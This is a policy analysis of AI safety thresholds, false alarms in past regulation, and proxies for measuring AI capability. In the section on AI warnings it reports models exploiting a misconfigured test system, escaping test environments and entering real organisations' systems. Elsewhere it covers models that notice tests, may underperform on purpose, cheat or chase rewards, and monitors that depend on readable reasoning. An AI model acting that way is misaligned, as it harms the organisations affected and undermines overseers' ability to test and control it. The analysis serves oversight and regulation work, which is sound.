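Anthropic has already met or removed some of the triggers it set earlier. In 2023 it treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 it downgraded this to a "checkpoint" for further testing, because it had decided that these abilities did not warrant such strict protection. The AI research threshold that it met in November 2026 now requires much less of the company than it once would have. Under the closest equivalent in the 2025 policy, Anthropic needed enough security to resist theft by states, and would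 have had to pause if it could not provide it. That level of security is now only a recommendation to the industry. In early November the company was considering a further policy revision to keep people in charge of developing its most advanced models. At the end of the month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next one.

Critics can fairly point out that people who would once have called for a halt at these thresholds now watch companies pass them. But passing a threshold doesn't prove that the danger is real, since the people who set it may have put it in the wrong place. The 2023 threshold for autonomy, for example, was an admitted placeholder. When a company revises a threshold after finding out how close its own models are to it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or is weakening its commitment.

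The Carnegie Endowment primer treats voluntary promises as insufficient on their own. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try them out and that governments would then enforce those that proved practical. Anthropic can currently loosen its policy on the day it publishes the change. A law could require several months' notice before any loosening took effect, while letting companies tighten their policies at once. The notice period would sometimes keep a badly placed threshold in force too long. It would also have required Anthropic to meet the original insider standard before releasing Claude Opus 4, delaying the release if necessary.

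## How often early warnings have proved right

People who want regulators to act early and people who want them to wait disagree partly about how often past warnings proved right. Aaron Wildavsky, who defended trial and error, reviewed a series of American health and environmental scares in a 1995 book and judged most of them unfounded. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case histories, most about governments that ignored correct warnings. Both accounts could be accurate, because a regulator can receive many false alarms and still miss many real harms.

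### Why a good test can give mostly false alarms

Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 new products, of which 2% are dangerous. The test flags 90% of the dangerous products (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All products | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%, are real. The test makes few mistakes, but there are 49 harmless products for every dangerous one, so the 5% of harmless products it wrongly flags account for most of the alarms. If only 0.2% of products were dangerous, about 3.5% of alarms would be real.

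Even when few warnings prove right, acting on them can be justified if the first response is cheap. Suppose catching a dangerous product averts a $50 million loss and a closer investigation costs $1 million. Investigating all 670 flagged products would cost $670 million and could avert up to $9 billion in losses. Banning all 670 at $20 million each would cost $13.4 billion, more than the losses it would avert.

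The investigation also makes the next decision more likely to be right. If it is as accurate as the first test and its mistakes are unrelated, it will flag 162 of the 180 dangerous products and about 25 of the 490 harmless ones. About 87% of the products that fail both tests are then dangerous, and banning those is worthwhile. But the regulator also clears 18 dangerous products that the first test had flagged. The gain disappears if both tests share a flaw. For example, a second study in rats can't show that a tumour occurs only in rats.

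This table simplifies real decisions. Hazards are seldom so clear-cut, according to a National Academies chapter on the costs of the two errors.

### Ignored warnings about the environment

The European Environment Agency published the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* in 2001 and the second in 2013. The first covered hazards from 1896 to 2000 and included the BSE history by van Zwanenberg and Millstone. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors of that volume asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did about it. The gap between warning and action could be very long. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999.

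These histories show that governments have ignored warnings that proved right, but they can't show how often warnings prove right. Every case in the first volume was a missed harm, so the volume includes no false alarms. The editors knew this was a weakness and invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, went looking for such cases themselves. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few works by critics of regulation, including Wildavsky's. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Their verdicts were as follows:

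| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Fighting one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner show that critics' lists of supposed false alarms are unreliable, since they wrongly included the damage to the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But this does not establish their wider conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

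The count of false alarms is low partly because the definition puts the burden of proof on anyone who says an alarm was false. The 28 real risks, four false alarms and 32 disputed cases add up to 64 cases. The share of false alarms among these 64 cases could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the disputed cases were false alarms, to 56%, if all of them were. The definition also leaves out the MMR scare because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense for a study of regulation, but the warning was wrong, and vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents believed it.

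Some of the verdicts on real risks are also doubtful. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published the original count in *Risk Analysis*, as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) replied in the same journal with *Regulatory False Positives*, which called the idea excellent but criticised the criteria. He objected that Hansen and his colleagues had sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true value, or a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. The list of real risks includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the FDA classes as generally recognised as safe. Other verdicts seem odd in the other direction, such as the 2013 table's listing of BSE as a disputed case 17 years after British scientists linked it to a human disease.

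The larger problem is selection bias. Critics had picked the 88 cases because they looked like false alarms, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all precautionary rules were mistaken. That would require following up a random sample of rules.

### Saccharin and swine flu

In two of the four accepted false alarms, the government took precautions without restricting a product. It planted extra maize in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to return in force, and in 1976 it vaccinated people against a flu pandemic that never came.

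Studies in the 1970s found that saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the FDA's proposed ban in 1977 and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that caused cancer in rats does not operate in people, and Congress removed the label requirement in 2000. Saccharin stayed on sale throughout, so the mistake did fairly little harm. Hansen and Tickner argue that the scare even encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners.

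Their own cases don't support their further suggestion that governments can catch over-regulation quickly. The saccharin label lasted 23 years. The FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s, although researchers went on to find that irradiated food is safe to eat.

The swine flu programme began with much better reasons than its reputation suggests. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. One theory held that epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

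The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a $3.9 billion loss, it was worth spending $135 million on it as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. Nobody knew the probability, but few of the experts Ford consulted would have put it lower than that. The alarm proved false, but on this calculation the decision to prepare was still reasonable.

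The way officials carried out the vaccination programme is harder to defend. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others feared that distribution would take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. British researchers infected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed even minor symptoms, but the programme went ahead. By mid-December, after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, the CDC had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The rate was at least five times as high among vaccinated people as among others, and the CDC stopped the programme. Stockpiling would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the injuries, but vaccination might have started slowly if a pandemic came.

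### Drug signals that led to action

Drug regulators have a better record to study, because since 2007 American law has required the FDA to publish its potential safety signals every quarter. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) followed up all 603 signals that the FDA published from 2008 to 2019 based on its database of reports. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 signals and taken action on 322 of those (78%). Nearly every action included a change to the drug's label, and 59 included a public warning.

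The FDA decided both what to list as a signal and whether to act on it, so the 78% does not show how often its signals were right. Measuring that requires evidence from outside the FDA. For the 82 signals published in 2014–15, the researchers searched for other studies of the same drug and side effect. They found relevant research on 57 of the resolved signals, and for 17 of those, or 30%, at least one study supported the FDA's decision. They also checked Sentinel, the FDA's own system for analysing health records. It had relevant assessments of only four signals, and none supported the FDA's action.

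The unsupported signals were not necessarily false. About 70% of the 1,712 publications the researchers found were reports on single patients or small groups, which can rarely confirm or refute a signal. Every study could miss a real side effect that affects one patient in 50,000. The researchers also had no access to the FDA's unpublished evidence and did not consider what regulators in other countries had done, according to the journal's press release, which YubaNet (2022) reprinted. So somewhere between 30% and nearly all of the 57 decisions may have been right.

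Even the low figure would be tolerable for a label change, which imposes little burden and leaves the drug on sale, but it would be a bad basis for withdrawing drugs. Unnecessary warnings do some harm, since doctors may stop reading labels that list everything, but the study did not measure that harm.

Studying signals also can't show how many harms the system missed, so nobody knows its sensitivity. The FDA now receives more than two million reports a year, but a harm that nobody thinks to report, like most of the heart attacks rofecoxib caused, never becomes a signal.

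### Digital mergers that authorities allowed

Merger authorities have allowed almost every purchase by the large technology companies, so there are many possible missed harms to examine and hardly any possible false alarms.

Britain's competition authority commissioned a review of its predecessors' merger decisions, *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets* (Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues, 2019). The reviewers counted 299 companies that Amazon, Facebook and Google bought between 2008 and 2018. Nearly 60% were four years old or younger, an age at which it is very hard to tell which companies will grow. The reviewers also examined five British cases closely and asked separately whether each decision was reasonable on the evidence available then and whether the market turned out worse.

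The reviewers criticised the decisions to clear Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze in 2013. In both cases officials had found evidence of fast growth and promising plans, but dismissed it because the growth might not continue. The reviewers noted that evidence of future growth is almost never conclusive, so an authority that insists on conclusive evidence will almost never protect a young competitor.

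They could not settle the second question for either company. Facebook's share of the time British people spent on social networks fell from 86% in 2015 to 58% in 2018, while Instagram's rose from 4% to 11%. Advertisers paid Facebook and Instagram much more per hour of use than they paid rivals. That might reflect market power or better advertising, and the researchers had no independent Instagram for comparison. *Merger policy in digital markets*, the 2021 journal version of the research, concentrates on these two cases.

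The effect of Amazon's purchase of The Book Depository, an online bookseller, was easier to check because the reviewers could track book prices. Across 7,014 titles, the average price was 1.5% higher nine weeks after the clearance. Prices of a small group of bestsellers, which the reviewers expected the merger to affect less, rose by 3.1%, so the merger probably hadn't raised prices much. These figures cover only the first nine weeks, though, and Amazon closed The Book Depository in 2023.

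The remaining two cases involved travel websites. The reviewers found that Kayak tended to favour its new owner's hotel-booking site in its search results, but not enough to shut out rivals. The purchase of Trivago had been too small for review under British rules.

In September 2021 the US FTC presented an analysis of 616 purchases that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had made from 2010 to 2019 without having to report them. Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter said in prepared remarks (2021) that the FTC does not always know about all the transactions it should. At least 39% of the acquired companies whose age was known were under five years old, and more than half of the companies with staff figures had ten or fewer full-time employees outside sales. The analysis did not cover the deals' effects, so the killer acquisitions that economists found among drug companies could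 be common or rare among these purchases.

### Two warnings about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

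OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was apparently a false alarm. The delay probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse, because two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, after spending about $50,000 on computing. The warning was right about models that write text in general, but it came early. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operations, scams and fraud that people attempted with Anthropic's far more capable models between December 2025 and August 2026. The nine-month delay was only a small burden on OpenAI and the public, so it was a reasonable precaution even though the danger came from later models.

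The warnings about hacking have proved more accurate. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) predicted that AI would automate much of the skilled labour in cyberattacks. It considered technology that seemed plausible within five years. Nearly eight years later, in November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

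A more specific warning had come in September 2024, when OpenAI reported that its o1 model, while attempting a hacking exercise that had failed to start, found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to get the answer. The model did no damage, but it went outside the task's intended limits.

In the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed more serious versions of this:

- On 21 July OpenAI said that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts.
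- On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests, and it added a fourth case in September.
- On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access deliberately, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
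- On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's mistake gave it internet access, as CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports.
- In September Google confirmed that its Gemini models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express.

These incidents confirm that models can break into real systems without a person directing each step. They are weaker evidence that models will do so in ordinary use, because the testers had asked the models to hack. In Anthropic's own cases, the testers had also removed the usual safeguards and told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, which is closer to what the more worried researchers had predicted. Anthropic has given METR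 access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

The estimated rate of such behaviour depends on which set of transcripts is used as the denominator. Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the four known cases, a sensitivity of at most 75%. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Four cases amount to about one in 35,000 transcripts in the smaller set or one in 120 million in the larger.

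### What a fair score would need

At most two groups of AI warnings can be scored, one mostly wrong about the model it was about and the other mostly right. With one success in two, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 1% to 99%. Anthropic's 2025 warning about biological weapons can't be scored, because the company added safeguards and nobody knows what would have happened without them.

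The choice of cases is also suspect. People remember GPT-2 because it became a byword for exaggeration, and they remember the hacking warnings because of the summer of 2026. A fair score would need records that somebody began keeping before the outcomes were known:

- Each warning would name the models it covers, the harm it predicts and a deadline. GPT-2's warning fails at nine months and arguably succeeds at seven years.
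- The record would include harms that nobody predicted and a random sample of models that raised no alarm. Without these, nobody can calculate sensitivity or specificity.
- People with no stake in the warning or the product would judge the outcomes, and would report undecided cases separately.
- They would also note what developers did in response, since a warning that leads to good safeguards can look false afterwards.

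About 100 scored warnings would reduce the margin of error to roughly ten percentage points either side. AI developers could reach that number within a few years for fairly common events, such as a model getting past the limits of a test. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so a regulator would have to assume that people who predict common events well also predict catastrophes well.

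## Whether AI capabilities can be measured well enough to trigger action

An authority that wants to act on dangerous AI capabilities before anyone is hurt has to rely on a proxy, because nobody can measure a model's danger directly. A good proxy would track the danger, be available early enough to act on, be hard for developers to manipulate, and be open to checking by outsiders, but no proxy now in use meets all four criteria.

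### Training compute

Lawmakers chose training compute largely because a developer knows it before training begins and outsiders can estimate it from the chips. For example, 30,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second reach 10^26 operations in about 97 days. Compute was also once a fairly good indicator of capability, because for years developers improved their models mostly by training larger ones on more text.

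Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws around the world relied on this link, which might be weakening as models shifted towards using more computation when answering.

The link has since weakened for another reason. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this mostly to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run. Compute still matters a great deal, but companies use much of it on experiments that a limit on single runs doesn't cover.

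California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed that figure. A law that covers a company once any of its models crosses the threshold could therefore reach Anthropic, whereas a law that applies to each model separately would miss most of its models.

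Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. McCandlish believes the change would affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains models more efficiently. Outsiders cannot confirm this because developers usually keep these figures secret.

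Any fixed compute threshold will also become outdated. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 10^25 in two years, so setting the threshold at 10^25 instead of 10^26 would keep that capability covered for about two more years. The lower threshold would also cover more harmless models, which matters little if developers only have to submit documents but a lot if they have to delay a release.

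### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln *q* over the tokens in that text, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so it carries the same information.

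On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing safety limits on a single measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict text well, so this measure would reflect many abilities at once, including some that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks well.

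Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68–0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

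OpenAI may soon reach a loss of 0.70 on a fixed sample of its own code. Its best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about ten weeks and 0.68 in four months. At the older rate, it would have taken between one and a half and two and a half years. METR estimates that loss is falling four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

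Pachocki concedes four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Different developers' losses are hard to compare.
- A loss figure doesn't say which dangerous things a model can do.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go.

One reason losses are hard to compare between models is that developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a 25% chance. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss per token is 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, its loss per token is 0.69, though it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look much closer to any shared limit. Developers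 could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could prepare such a set fairly easily.

Kaplan's December post was a reply to Pachocki. It praised OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own losses, then gave three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many tests:

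| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

In 2026, by contrast, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching break in two capability indices. Three METR researchers hypothesized in a note that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when they answer, which would affect test scores but not loss. Whatever the reason, a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

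Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measurement. They normally want their models to look good, but under a limit they would want the loss to look high, and customers wouldn't mind. They could change how the final part of training is run, or let the format of the test data drift away from what the model had learned. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

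A company could lower its model's capability scores by testing the model badly, with poor tools or too little computing time. Kaplan's argument that capability scores are safer leaves this out, because it assumes a company could lower them only by making its product worse or by lying. Kaplan's own comparison shows how much the set-up can matter, since Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

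The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, measured misbehaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and it is weak evidence because it covers only four models and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test. Kaplan also accepts Pachocki's opposing concern that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

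Larsen and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. They would support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party enforced it, but they prefer other measures. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Companies would also keep discovering better training methods that they weren't allowed to use, and could quickly make up the lost progress once the limit ended.

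One alternative is to measure compute again but include much more of it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict all the computing a company uses to improve its models' capabilities, including experiments. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. This measure would become obsolete more slowly as algorithms improve, but an auditor would need to see what a company's chips are doing as well as how many it has.

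### Capability indices

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one scale. Such an index includes the effects of reinforcement learning. But nobody can calculate it before a model exists, and outsiders can calculate it only for models they can use, which excludes any that a company keeps to itself. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index, against 179.4 for the best model it had released.

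The margin of error is about as large as that gap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its threshold at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether the model had reached it.

A high score also doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. A regulator worried about biological weapons would learn little from a score that rose because a model got better at mathematics.

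A more basic problem, according to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), is that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size. A thermometer's degrees are all the same, but nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 on a capability index is as big an improvement as going from 170 to 180. Lewis accepts that scores usually rank models correctly, and a rule that applies above a certain score needs only that ranking. The objection is much more serious for a rule that applies when progress doubles in speed, like Anthropic's threshold for AI research, because measuring a doubling requires equal units.

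### Tests that models outgrow

Testing for a particular dangerous ability avoids some of these problems if the test is hard enough. For METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities useful in AI research. They concluded in November that these abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

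*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced one of METR's best-known measures, the 50% time horizon. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take people two hours. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a model solves nearly all of them, its horizon is probably more than eight hours, but it could be 20 hours or 200.

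Longer tasks cost more to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A government could afford that many times over, so the cost doesn't justify a lack of harder tests. Time is a bigger problem. Collecting the human results would take 20 specialists four weeks of full-time work, and better models might make the tasks too easy soon afterwards.

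### Trials with people

For biological weapons, the most important thing to measure is how much a model helps a person. An uplift trial gives some participants a model and others only the internet, then compares how well they do. Such a trial is the closest anyone can safely get to measuring *s*, the increase in an attacker's chance of success.

Early trials found that access to a language model had little effect. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a model made little appreciable difference to their plans. At about the same time, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of their answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference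 was statistically significant. By 2025, volunteers using Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored two and a half times as high as those of volunteers without it.

Assessing written plans does not test whether people can carry them out. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of harmless tasks in a laboratory over several weeks. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

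The trial was too small to rule out that the models gave useful help. Only about nine participants finished the core tasks, so chance could easily hide a real effect. The trial would have needed about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6% to 12%. It also tested models from mid-2025, which companies have since replaced with far more capable ones.

A large laboratory trial can provide the most relevant evidence, but the results come late. An authority could order one to check the cheaper tests, by measuring how well a good score on a written plan predicts success in the laboratory. It couldn't reasonably wait for a trial before deciding about each new model.

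### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the poor match between a model's test results before release and its later behaviour the "evaluation gap". Tests can overstate capability if a model does well on tidy questions with known answers but fails at messy work, or understate it if users later give the model better tools and instructions.

Some models can also tell that they may be in a test, and may then behave differently. METR tried to allow for this when it tested GPT-5. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately, though the review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in its results. Both checks need the developer's cooperation, and the review works only while models write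 their reasoning in a form that people or other models can follow.

A regulator can learn more when a model completes a dangerous task than when it fails. If the model succeeds under fair conditions, it has the ability, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have used poor methods, or the model may not have used its full ability.

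### How fast AI speeds up AI research

Both companies' proposals aim partly to prevent AI from improving itself faster than people can supervise it. The relevant measure is the speed of research inside a company, where most of the evidence is also held.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

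Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold Anthropic had set, a doubling, is near the middle of that interval. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Lewis's objection also applies here, because the calculation uses Anthropic's capability index and assumes that its points are equal in size.

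Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted material. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

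The company's reason is fair, because competitors could use some of this information. But a regulator could read the evidence in confidence, as the FDA does with drug companies' trade secrets. The redactions are an argument for giving an official body access, and they also show how easily public and private accounts can differ. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor".

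In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure, the share of its research and development work that AI leads. It estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and a company could change the figure by changing what counts as leading.

This share doesn't directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). In practice AI also helps with work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger. The share is more useful as a measure of supervision, because it indicates how much research depends on people checking decisions they did not make. A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months would justify a regulator's questions even if the exact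 figure is wrong.

### Estimating harms nobody has seen

All these proxies measure what AI can do or how fast it is improving. To decide whether a capability justifies costly action, a regulator also needs some idea of the harm it could cause. Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to estimate harms that have never happened.

One method for estimating catastrophic risk divides catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has yet imagined. An estimate based only on history covers only the first group. In this method, one team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the results. Repeating this cycle gradually moves events from the unimagined group into the imagined one.

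In the simplest version of their model, the expected loss per year is the number of events expected each year multiplied by the average loss per event. Suppose the underwriters expect one scenario once in 500 years at a cost of $100 billion, and another once in 10,000 years at $5 trillion. The expected losses are $200 million and $500 million a year. An estimate based on the record of past events would be zero. A precaution that prevented a tenth of both losses would be worth up to $70 million a year.

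Keeping the two teams apart matters because people who have just written a frightening story tend to believe it. Detail also helps the underwriters, because they can ask how likely each step is. An implausible story may then become much less convincing.

The paper's precedent supports using the method to estimate the size of a loss, though not its probability. Under the American government's terrorism insurance programme, insurers estimate what they would lose if, for instance, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. They can give a reasonable answer because they know what they have insured there, and they don't have to estimate how likely the attack is. Underwriters have no comparable records for estimating the likelihood of an AI-assisted attack, and could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The method would be most useful for estimating the size of a loss and for finding scenarios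 that developers should test. Its probabilities would be guesses, but underwriters would at least have to write them down, with reasons that others could dispute.

### What each proxy could trigger

| Proxy | Tracks danger | First reading | Resists gaming | Outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weakly, and less each year | Before training | Fairly well, but better algorithms keep a model below the line | Roughly |
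| Pretraining loss | Partly | Before reinforcement learning | Poorly | Only with access to code and data |
| Capability index | Broad ability only | After training | Fairly well | Yes, for released models |
| Hard tests of one ability | Well if the model passes, less if it fails | After training | Only if the testers are independent | With access to the model |
| Trials with people | Best | Months after training | Fairly well | Yes, if published |
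| Speed of AI research | For one kind of danger | During development | Poorly | Hardly |

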